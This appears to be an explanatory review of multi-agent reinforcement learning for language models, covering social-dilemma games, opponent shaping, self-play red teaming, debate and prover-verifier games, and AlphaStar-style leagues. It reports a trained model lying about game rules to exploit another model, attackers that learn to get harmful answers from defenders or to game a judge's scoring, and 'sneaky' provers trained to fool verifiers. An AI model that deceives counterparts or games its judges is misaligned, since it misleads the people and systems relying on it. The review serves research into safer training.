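Suppose Alice values hats at 10 and everything else at 1, while Bob values books at 10 and everything else at 1. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they share the balls, each gets 105 points. If only Alice asks for everything, she gets about 112 and Bob gets 53. If both ask for everything, each gets 60. Asking for everything when Bob does not gains Alice only about 7 points and lowers Bob's score by 52, but it is also her best reply when Bob asks for everything.

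Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before requesting coins. Players can lie about their hands, but both hands become public before the next round. Players who tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they average 27.5.

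### Why defection keeps gaining ground

Piche and colleagues first used multi-agent GRPO, which extends GRPO from single tasks to whole games. The method runs several games from the same random starting conditions, such as item values. It scores each move by taking the points the player earned from that round onwards and subtracting the average from the other games in the group. Each player learns only from its own points, and in self-play both players are the current version of one model.

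Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q, whatever happened earlier. Cooperating then earns 3q points a round on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The gain from defecting is

(1 + 4q) − 3q = 1 + q.

Defecting therefore earns more than cooperating against every opponent of this kind, and the gap is largest against the most cooperative ones. If two copies each cooperate 80% of the time, their cooperative moves earn 2.4 points on average and their defections 4.2. Training makes both copies defect more often, and their average reward falls from 2.76 to 1 once both always defect. The harm from one copy's defection lowers only the other copy's reward, which discourages that other copy from cooperating.

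The calculation changes when the opponent reacts. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Steady defection earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which comes to 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14. Alternating between the two earns about 26.

However, the opponent must react strongly to defection. If the opponent cooperates 90% of the time after the player cooperates, a single defection immediately gains the player 1.9 points. For that defection to lose points overall, the opponent's rate of cooperation in the next round would have to drop below about 20%. Copies of a friendly model that forgives easily will therefore learn to defect when trained against each other.

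These calculations also assume that nobody knows when the game will end. If the players know which round is last, they gain by defecting in it because nobody can retaliate, and the same reasoning applies to the round before. Piche and colleagues trained on games of fixed length, but they saw no difference when they made the length random.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can account for an opponent's reactions within a game, because a move's score includes the points from later rounds. But it ignores how the player's behaviour affects the opponent's training. If Alice punished greed consistently, Bob's policy would shift towards cooperation over many updates and Alice would benefit, but her own update doesn't credit her for that. When both players start out reacting only weakly to each other's moves, both learn to defect before either has learnt to punish.

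### Greedy play across model families

The models included Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them began above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players and then collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models began with low scores and went straight to greedy play. So only in the prisoner's dilemma did every model lose cooperation it had at the start.

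In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for the maximum of every item, even those they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins.

A separate group found the same drift with a different model and training algorithm. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of Gemma-2-2B models with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates advantages with a second learned function. Over five runs of the prisoner's dilemma, both learners settled on defection and averaged 1 point a round.

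Language models often cooperate before anyone trains them on games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in almost every round of a prisoner's dilemma, regardless of how many past rounds they could see. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw eighty.

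A high rate of cooperation between copies of a model is weak evidence of how the model would treat a defector. Two players who always cooperate produce the same record as two who play tit-for-tat, but only the tit-for-tat players would resist exploitation.

Ordinary post-training also seems to make models less cooperative before they are trained against each other. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three snapshots from each of seven model lineages: the base model, the model after imitation, and the model after preference training or reinforcement learning. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with forty past rounds visible, the base models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time, the imitation-trained models 13% to 16%, and the final models 9% to 12%. The base models' rate hardly changed when the payoffs did, so some of their cooperation may have been close to random. But the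 post-trained models also cooperated less on average than the base models in the study's five other two-action games. Most of the drop came during imitation training, which is also when the Olmo Think models lost most of their variety.

### Exploiting a model that keeps cooperating

Leaving a cooperative model alone is not necessarily safe, because another model can learn to exploit it. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take advantage of the large one, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. The small model sometimes misstated the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted.

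This result is an average over three runs. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, gave a similar result. Both targets used a low reasoning setting, and a model that reasoned for longer might well recognize that scissors do not beat rock. The attacker also had unlimited practice against an opponent that could not adapt.

Another remedy is to reward each agent for the total points of both players. Agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly with each other, averaging 49.9 of a possible 50 points. But against greedy agents, which were trained for their own points, they got 17.5 while the greedy agents got 50.6. A summed reward gives an agent no reason to stop cooperating with a greedy partner, because handing over the coins can still raise the total.

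### Advantage Alignment

Researchers had seen the same problem in small neural networks, and one response was opponent shaping, which trains an agent to influence what its opponent learns. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in which each agent models the update that its opponent is about to make. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA's creators were surprised when their agents rediscovered tit-for-tat in a game where ordinary learners kept defecting. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

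*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a method that takes less computation and proved that LOLA had implicitly been doing the same thing. The method assumes that the opponent picks actions in proportion to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the opponent can expect after an action and β measures how sharply it responds to differences in Q. (This β is not the penalty weight from the KL formula.) If Bob does something that helps Alice, and Alice then does something that helps Bob, she raises the Q of his original action. If Bob fits the assumption, he will choose that action more often.

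Let Aₜ be Alice's advantage in round t and Bₜ Bob's. Plain GRPO changes the probability of Alice's move in proportion to Aₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k, and γ is the discount factor. The sum records how well things have been going for Alice lately, and Bₜ measures how good her present move is for Bob.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and only the previous round matters. Alice considers a generous move that takes 1 from her and gives Bob 2. If her advantage in the previous round was +2, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the move's weight is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = +2.24, so generosity becomes more likely. If her previous advantage was −2, the weight is −4.24 and generosity becomes less likely. Plain GRPO would give the move a weight of −1 in both cases. When recent rounds have gone badly for Alice, the added term also favours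 moves that hurt Bob, so she learns to punish him.

To apply this to language models, Piche and colleagues estimated the advantages from groups of whole games, as in multi-agent GRPO. They also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent and drew the opponent from it with a fixed probability in each game. Otherwise, the opponent was the current version. The table shows the average points per round for Qwen-2.5-7B over eight training runs. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the first player named.

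| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and an unconditional cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy agent | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and a greedy agent | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

In Split No-Comm, the agents scored 109.8 points, about 86% of what two perfect cooperators would earn. Two greedy players would earn 65% of that maximum, so the agents covered about three fifths of the distance between greed and full cooperation. Much of the shortfall may come from the two runs out of eight that ended in greedy play. If those two scored at the greedy level in this game, the other six averaged about 119 points, or 93% of the maximum.

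The trained agents lost little to greedy opponents and took somewhat more than their share from opponents that never retaliated. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat had a similar result in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents with plain multi-agent GRPO against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. Plain GRPO had made every model greedy in self-play, but against these opponents, which punished greed, the new agents learnt to cooperate, as the tit-for-tat calculation predicts.

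So far the method has worked only on Qwen-2.5 models. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo 3 on Trust-and-Split without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model wrote malformed answers. Training also needs the other agent's advantages, which rival companies would be unlikely to share, though the trained agent can play without them. The games had only two players, and tit-for-tat is harder to apply with more players because withholding cooperation from one defector can also punish everyone else.

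Opponent shaping does not necessarily lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues built a different version for language models, in which one agent waits through several of its opponent's updates before making its own, so it can learn how its play changes the opponent's policy. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, this agent steered its opponent into play it could exploit. In games where the players' interests were more closely aligned, it steered both towards better results. Advantage Alignment gives both agents the same rule, which may partly explain why neither gains much at the other's expense.

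### Which opponents make a difference

The buffer of earlier agents is the part of this design closest to a varied population. When Piche and colleagues switched off the Advantage Alignment term and kept the buffer, all three runs became greedy in every game. The agents averaged 1.0 point in the prisoner's dilemma, 83.5 in Split No-Comm and 29.0 in Trust-and-Split, compared with greedy levels of 1, 82.5 and 27.5. Training against past opponents made no noticeable difference to plain GRPO.

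A likely reason is that the older copies varied in how often they cooperated but not in how firmly they punished defection. By the formula above, defection is the better response both to a copy that cooperates 80% of the time and to one that cooperates 20% of the time, so training against a buffer that contains both still rewards defection.

When combined with Advantage Alignment, the buffer did matter in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without it fell to the greedy level. If a quarter of runs would fail anyway, all three would fail by chance less than 2% of the time, so the effect is probably real. Removing the buffer changed little in the other two games.

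A February 2026 result from Google seems to point the other way. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no shaping term, by changing the opponents. Their agents were small networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They played half their games against another learner and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random numbers: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced.

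The random strategies are as likely to reward a defection in the next round as to punish it, so they do not favour cooperation directly. To trace their effect, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against these strategies. It learnt to work out what its opponent was like during a game and to adjust. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learnt extortion, which means playing so that the opponent's best reply is to cooperate while the extorter keeps the larger share. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

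The agents defected when the researchers removed the random strategies. They also defected when the researchers kept the random strategies but told the agents at the start of each game which opponent they faced. An agent that already knows its opponent does not need to adapt during play, so there is no adaptation for the opponent to influence.

This does not contradict Piche and colleagues, because both groups found that learners who meet only other learners end up defecting. The studies differ in how the opponents vary. Old copies of one agent are all stages of a single training run, whereas the random strategies respond to the same history in many different ways. Weis and colleagues expect their result to carry over to language models, which already adapt to what is in their prompt, but they trained only small networks. An obvious next experiment would be to repeat Piche and colleagues'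 prisoner's dilemma with half the games played against random strategies.

In both studies, too, the researchers supplied the variety. Weis and colleagues drew their fixed strategies at random and never trained them, so the variety among them could not shrink as the learners trained. The learners all moved towards cooperation.

### One conditional strategy

Advantage Alignment replaces a greedy strategy with a better one, but it does not encourage the agents to differ from one another. Each learns a version of the same rule, which is to cooperate with cooperators and punish the rest. The versions differ in how forgiving they are. In the published examples from the prisoner's dilemma and Trust-and-Split, the agent forgave an opponent who returned to cooperation, while in an example from Split No-Comm, it kept defecting after a single offence. It is unclear whether that difference comes from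 the game or the particular run.

Piche and colleagues measured points, not strategies, so their results give little information about how many ways of playing an agent still has. Strategies would be hard to count because a reciprocating agent shows its alternatives only when provoked. Two tit-for-tat players choose A in every round, so their actions have zero entropy, as do those of two agents that can only choose A. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to pair each agent with many partners and compare its responses.

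Competition can also make agents differ. The prisoner's dilemma gives them no reason to, because an agent's best move is the same whatever its opponent does. But Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained pairs of ordinary learners on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other driver swerves, and swerving is best if the other goes straight. In each of ten runs, the pair settled into one of the game's two stable outcomes, where one agent swerves and the other goes straight, although each agent still ended up with a single fixed role.

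## Attackers and defenders trained together

Unlike agents in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that tries to get unsafe answers out of a chatbot has a reason to vary its play, because an attack that works today may fail once the chatbot has learnt to resist it. Developers call such testing red teaming. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presented Self-RedTeam, in which one model learns to attack and defend at the same time. Its attacks were far more varied than those of a model trained against a fixed defender. Later experiments suggest that a learning defender may sometimes only delay the attacks' loss of variety.

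### One model in two roles

Each game starts with a plain request, which may be harmful or benign. The model first plays the attacker, rewriting the request to make it harder to handle correctly, and the same model then plays the defender and answers the rewritten version. It reasons privately in both roles and passes on only the final text. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

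The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the defender's total with the sign reversed. If each of the two parts is worth 1 point, the defender's totals are as follows.

| Request | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
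|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign | 0 | +2 | 0 |

On an even mix of harmful and benign requests, a defender that refused everything would average 1 point, and one that could tell the two kinds apart would average 2. Outside this zero-sum game, both roles earn a smaller reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign ones benign.

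Liu and colleagues prove that the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt if the core game reaches an equilibrium. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. The theorem does not show that training reaches this equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. The theorem also doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Once no attack works, an attacker that repeats one failing attack does no worse than one that tries many, so any variety has to arise earlier in training.

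### How a moving target could preserve variety

Suppose an attacker has two tactics, A and B, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time against a fixed defender. Training will push it towards A, and it never needs B. Now suppose the defender learns, and each tactic's success rate falls by up to 40 percentage points in proportion to how often the attacker uses it. If the attacker uses A with probability p, the success rates are

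A: 0.6 − 0.4p

B: 0.5 − 0.4(1 − p).

Tactics A and B have equal payoffs when the attacker uses A with probability p = 0.625. If the attacker uses A more often than that, B becomes the better choice and training moves the attacker back toward B, so it keeps both tactics.

This works only if the defender can reduce the best tactic's success rate enough to remove its advantage over the others. If the defender's learning lowers a tactic's success rate by at most 5 percentage points, A still succeeds 55% of the time when the attacker uses nothing else, and B's success rate stays lower.

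The defender also has to respond quickly. If it responds late, the attacker may switch entirely to A before A stops working, and then entirely to B. If the defender loses its resistance to A while learning to resist B, the attacker can alternate between them indefinitely. It would then use both attacks over the whole training run, but mostly just one at almost any moment. Game researchers address this problem by keeping pools of old opponents to train against.

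### Tactics after 200 steps

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. Near the end of training, they sampled about 250 attacks from each set-up, starting from the same requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each attack to the best-fitting entry in a published list of 35 tactics.

| | Attacker trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
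| Entropy | 0.90 bits | 2.20 bits |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The effective number of tactics is 2 to the power of the entropy. The attacker trained alone used its most common tactic in 214 of 248 attacks. In self-play, the second and third most common tactics made up 27.6% and 24.4% of attacks, so the top three still accounted for about 82%.

The self-play attacker also scored 17.8% higher than the attacker trained alone on a measure of how much the attacks differ in meaning, which agrees with the tactic counts. But the untrained model scored 0.832, close to the self-play attacker's 0.866, so self-play seems mainly to have prevented a loss of variety.

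Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks are new, citing the base model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. It was 24.7 for self-play attacks and 8.6 for the comparison attacks. In the main text, the lower figure is for the attacker trained alone, but in the table it is for the untrained base model. If the table is right, the gap is weak evidence, because any model assigns low perplexity to its own writing.

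### What produced the variety

The researchers attribute the variety to attacker and defender learning together, rather than to any other ingredient. They report that entropy was still 2.08 bits without extra imitation training. However, when they removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, below even the attacker trained alone, so a learning defender was not enough to produce the variety.

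It is unclear why reasoning helped here but made play less varied in the board games. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that reasoning kept the defender from refusing too much. Without reasoning, the two Llama defenders answered only 53% and 47% of benign requests written to look harmful. An attacker facing such a defender can score by repeating much the same benign request, so it gains little by varying its requests.

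The share of rewrites that stayed harmful or benign as instructed also fell to about 60% for the attacker trained alone, so its lack of variety may come partly from not following the requests. On benign requests, the gap between the set-ups was smaller, with 4.9 effective tactics for the attacker trained with a defender and 3.3 for the one trained alone.

GPT-4o's labels may also be unreliable. If it gave several similar labels to the same tactic, the three leading tactics in self-play could be closer to one. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the same classifier labelled both sets, but a sample labelled by people would be a useful check.

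Rotation is harder to rule out. The attacks came from roughly the last ten training steps, so a slow rotation should have produced one dominant tactic. But the attacker could have been halfway through switching tactics during those steps. The attacks stayed diverse in meaning throughout training, which makes this less likely, but only tactic counts from many points in training would settle the question.

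### Freezing the defender

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce a loss of diversity that *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reported when attacker and defender trained together. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, rewarded only for success, and the defender was a separate, smaller model. Over three runs, attacks on the same request became 37% to 39% less diverse in meaning, even as they became much more successful.

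The most common tactic also changed. One tactic fell from 53% of successful attacks early in training to 16% at the end, while another rose from 14% to 63%. This was a single shift, not a cycle, but a sample taken during it could have shown a more even mix of tactics than one taken before or after.

A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested the moving-target explanation by comparing a learning defender with a frozen one. In a third run, the attacker learnt at half the usual rate. The table gives the percentage of the untrained attacker's diversity that remained after training.

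| | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 49.6 | 51.9 |
| Learning defender | 89.1 | 55.2 |
| Learning defender, slower attacker | 99.5 | 70.5 |

The learning defender delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, diversity averaged 93% with the learning defender and 68% with the frozen one, so the attacker's slower progress does not fully explain the delay. When at least 70% of attacks succeeded, it averaged 55% with the learning defender and 51% with the frozen one.

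Each set-up had only one run, and chance mattered early on. The first two runs in the table had identical settings for their first two updates, but their diversity already differed by 16 points. In the three earlier runs, which also had learning defenders, 70% to 76% of the diversity remained after 12 updates, so the 89% figure probably overstates the delay. The later figures are more reliable, since those three runs also ended low, at 60% to 64%.

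Tava suggests that the reward may make attacks more alike. In all 72 attacker updates from the earlier runs, successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in general did. New attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, and this advantage was about as large after the defender had been updated. This pattern resembles the two-tactic example with a weak defender. Each defender update took only about 12 optimisation steps, and 57% to 65% of the attacks in training still succeeded near the end. By contrast, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless answers almost every time by the end of training.

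The two results may therefore be compatible, since a strong response from the defender may preserve variety while a weak one only delays its loss. But the studies also differ in their rewards, their use of reasoning and what they measured. Liu and colleagues counted tactics across many requests, while Tava compared attacks on the same request. These measures can move in opposite directions. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of tactics became more even while attacks that used the same tactic grew more alike. Repeating the frozen-defender comparison with much longer defender updates would show whether the strength of the defender's response explains the different results.

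### Forgetful defenders and fooled judges

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat the defender's forgetting as a second failure alongside the attacker's narrowing. They measure forgetting by replaying old attacks against the current defender and averaging the rise in the attacks' success rates. They argue that each failure worsens the other, because a narrow attacker gives the defender practice against only a few tactics, and a defender that forgets lets the attacker return to old ones.

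Their remedy includes a memory of successful attacks. If an attack has s recorded successes and f failures, its estimated chance of working is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

An attack with one success and no failures has an estimated success rate of 2/3. One refusal lowers this to 1/2, so a lucky refusal does not remove the attack from practice. The method gradually discounts old results because the defender keeps changing, and it replays attacks that seem dangerous or whose success rate is still uncertain. It also rewards the attacker for variety, so a gain in variety would not show that a learning defender is enough by itself to produce it.

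The judge can also fail. If the attacker finds a scoring error that the defender cannot correct, it keeps earning reward from that error and has no incentive to look for other attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a reward that an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which counted as neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds of training, but its successful attacks were scored as less convincing, with the average falling from 4.8 to 2.4 out of 5.

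Another risk of sharing one model between the roles is that the attacker may refuse to write attacks. When Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B in Self-RedTeam, the attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, compared with about 0.1% or less for Qwen models. They attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse, which carried over into the attacker role.

### Whether varied attacks made the defender safer

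The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percent. The first two columns cover its results on requests written to mislead it, and the last gives its win rate against a GPT-4 model on ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues added "imitation", which is extra training on the original model's answers, to preserve the model's general ability.

| Training | Harmful requests that got harmful answers | Benign requests answered | Win rate |
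|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender alone | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without reasoning | 30.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Defender alone, with imitation | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with imitation | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play made the defender considerably safer than training it alone did, though it also refused slightly more benign requests. Three outside attack programs that adapt to their target also did worse against it, but the most effective one still succeeded on 66% of test cases, down from 76%.

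These results do not show that variety was responsible. Self-play without reasoning had the least varied attacks, yet its defender gave fewer harmful answers than the defender trained using the full method with imitation. Self-play also supplied 50% more training examples, and the defender trained alone seems to have received mostly plain requests. A better comparison would train one defender on a fixed set of varied attacks and another on the same number of attacks that resemble each other.

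### Debate and proof checking

Debate and judges that look for mistakes, both of which Sutskever mentioned, resemble red teaming because an opponent can learn to expose a weak argument. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions. Model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win, but did not improve when a single model had been trained to persuade them without an opponent.

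In a prover-verifier game, a helpful prover writes correct, convincing solutions, a "sneaky" prover writes convincing but incorrect ones, and a verifier learns to tell them apart. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) uses one model for both provers and tells it which role to play. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving from explaining, with one model finding the answer and another turning it into a proof that the verifier can check. The sneaky version is given the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. The paper proves that if the verifier commits to its policy first, the explanations are faithful and the verifier is reliable at equilibrium. As with Self-RedTeam, the theorem doesn't address how diverse the strategies are.

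These studies focused on accuracy and checkable reasoning, and their main results do not show whether agents learn more ways of arguing. The moving-target explanation suggests that a sneaky prover might vary its arguments more than a helpful one, because it has to find a new deception whenever the verifier learns to spot the old one. A helpful prover can keep using any style of proof that the verifier accepts, so it may settle on just one.

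## Leagues and partner populations in games

An attacker and a defender can keep changing tactics without either becoming better overall. Suppose a developer trains a series of rock-paper-scissors players, each to beat the one before it. If the first plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock again. The fourth player is no better than the first, and the cycle repeats forever.

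A game is non-transitive if A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. No single score can rank the players of such a game, so beating the latest opponent is not necessarily progress. The usual remedy is to train against many earlier opponents as well. Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives pseudo-code for several algorithms that do this, which differ mainly in how they mix the old opponents.

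### Responding to the whole history

In fictitious self-play, each new player learns the best response to an even mixture of all earlier players. If the first player again chooses rock, and players repeat the last gesture when two are equally good, the next three players choose paper, the next six scissors, and the next nine rock, with each later run three longer than the one before. After about 15,000 players, the gestures' shares of the history are 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7%, close to the equilibrium of a third each. The variety exists only in the whole collection. Each player makes only one gesture, so a developer who kept just the newest player would have one that is easy to beat.

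The simple cycle also plays each gesture a third of the time, but only because the payoffs are symmetrical. If a win with rock took two points from the loser instead of one, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter each. The simple cycle would still play each gesture a third of the time, so an opponent who always played rock would gain an average of a third of a point per round. Fictitious self-play would approach the new equilibrium, as it does in any two-player zero-sum game.

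Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) need fewer players. The method plays every pair in the collection against each other, calculates the equilibrium mixture of the existing players, trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with only rock, the method first adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is paper alone, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium is then a third of each, which no gesture can beat, so the method stops with three players. The drawback is the number of pairings, which is about 405,000 for 900 players.

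### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for StarCraft II, a video game about gathering resources, raising armies and fighting. In 2019 it reached the game's highest league, with a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how ordinary reinforcement learning loses strategies in this game. The agent spends the most practice on the strategies that are easiest to improve. The others then seem weaker because it has practised them less, so it abandons them even if they could have worked.

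*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league in which twelve agents trained simultaneously, all starting from a policy that imitated human games. At intervals, the system added a frozen copy of each agent to the league as a new player. The agents differed in which opponents they played and whether they were ever reset to the starting policy.

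| Agents | Opponents | Return to the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and old main agents they can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or earlier versions when the current ones are too strong | After every saved copy |
| 6 league exploiters | All saved players | After a quarter of saved copies |

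The league did not pick saved players evenly. If x is the agent's chance of beating a given player, the probability of meeting that player was proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ,

where a larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. An even mixture would let an agent ignore rare but devastating counter-strategies. The league ended with almost 900 players, so one opponent that always won would have lowered an agent's average win rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

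In smaller experiments with one race, pure self-play produced agents almost as strong as those trained with a mixture of self-play and past opponents, with ratings of 1,519 and 1,540. But the self-play agents forgot more of how to beat earlier versions. Their win rate against the past version that beat them most often averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that also trained against past opponents. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

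Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players and found about 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains some of the gap. But if main agents made up a quarter of the players and cycles were equally common among all players, nearly 48,000 cycles would have involved only main agents. The exploiters supplied most of the non-transitive variety, while the main agents mostly improved.

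The variety of strategies in the league helped train one robust player for each race. DeepMind entered only these main agents in the online games against people. The exploiters were training opponents, and many of their strategies would have failed against anyone prepared for them.

The league's variety came from human knowledge as well as competition. The designers penalised agents for moving away from the human-trained policy, and sometimes rewarded main agents for following a build order taken from a human game. According to DeepMind, even a good league would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without this human knowledge. The league also needed a lot of computing power, with each agent training on 32 specialised processors for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt with less. Giving the exploiters a full training period took more than ten days and left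 the league with few players, while shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to challenge the main agent.

### Choosing an opponent of the right strength

For agents that were losing too often, AlphaStar had a second rule that weighted opponents in proportion to x(1 − x), where x is the agent's win rate. This weight is largest when the agent wins half its games. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) found that evenly matched opponents also suit a language model. Qwen2-7B played six games, including Connect Four, Liar's Dice and a small form of poker. Its opponents ranged from one that moved at random to one that used tree search, which simulates possible continuations before choosing a move. The model played 1,000 rounds of each game against each opponent.

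The researchers then scored each move by the model's win rate in games where it played that move. They trained the model first to imitate moves with win rates above 50%, then to prefer those moves over the rest. The untrained model won 57% of games against the random player, won as often as it lost against itself, and won between 5% and 35% of games against tree search, depending on how many continuations the search simulated.

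Self-play produced the most moves and the most even balance of good and bad ones, and it improved the model most. Zhang and colleagues explain that in a one-sided match the stronger player keeps winning with the same few moves, so the games contain less variety. When they duplicated moves from games against a weak tree search to match the number from self-play, the trained model got worse. Matching the numbers of good and bad moves as well lowered its win rate by a further 3%.

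These results support training on varied games, but they are counts of moves, not strategies. Some of the difference could come from one-sided games ending sooner. All the games came from the model before it was trained, so the experiment shows which opponent is most useful at the start, but not whether self-play would keep its variety over many rounds. The social-dilemma agents, which also played copies of themselves, all ended up with one greedy strategy.

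### Separate contests, similar results

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) followed competition over many rounds and compared the results of 96 independent runs. It used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and edited the programs but did not itself learn. In each round, an evolutionary search looked for a program that did well in a battle against all the winners of earlier rounds.

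A program earns more the longer it survives and the fewer rivals survive with it. In a battle between two programs, there are two points to share, spread evenly over time. If one crashes halfway through, each has earned half a point, and the survivor gets the remaining point.

For comparison, the researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied with 96% of the human programs, but a typical one did so against only 28%. Programs from the longer contests did better against a wide range of opponents in later rounds, and one beat or tied with 85% of the human programs. When each new program faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%.

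Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human programs and scored each run's winners against 317 human programs. These scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on, while the source code varied about as much as before. The convergence in performance was weak, absent from some runs and visible only when the researchers pooled them. At the fitted rate, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

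Some of this convergence follows from the programs getting better. Two programs that beat every human opponent by the same margin have identical scores, even if one wins by copying itself and the other by planting bombs in memory. If scores count only wins and losses, the variance between runs is 0.25 when half of them can beat a given opponent and 0.09 when 90% can, whatever methods they use. The result shows that competition made performance more uniform, but not whether the programs also came to use the same methods.

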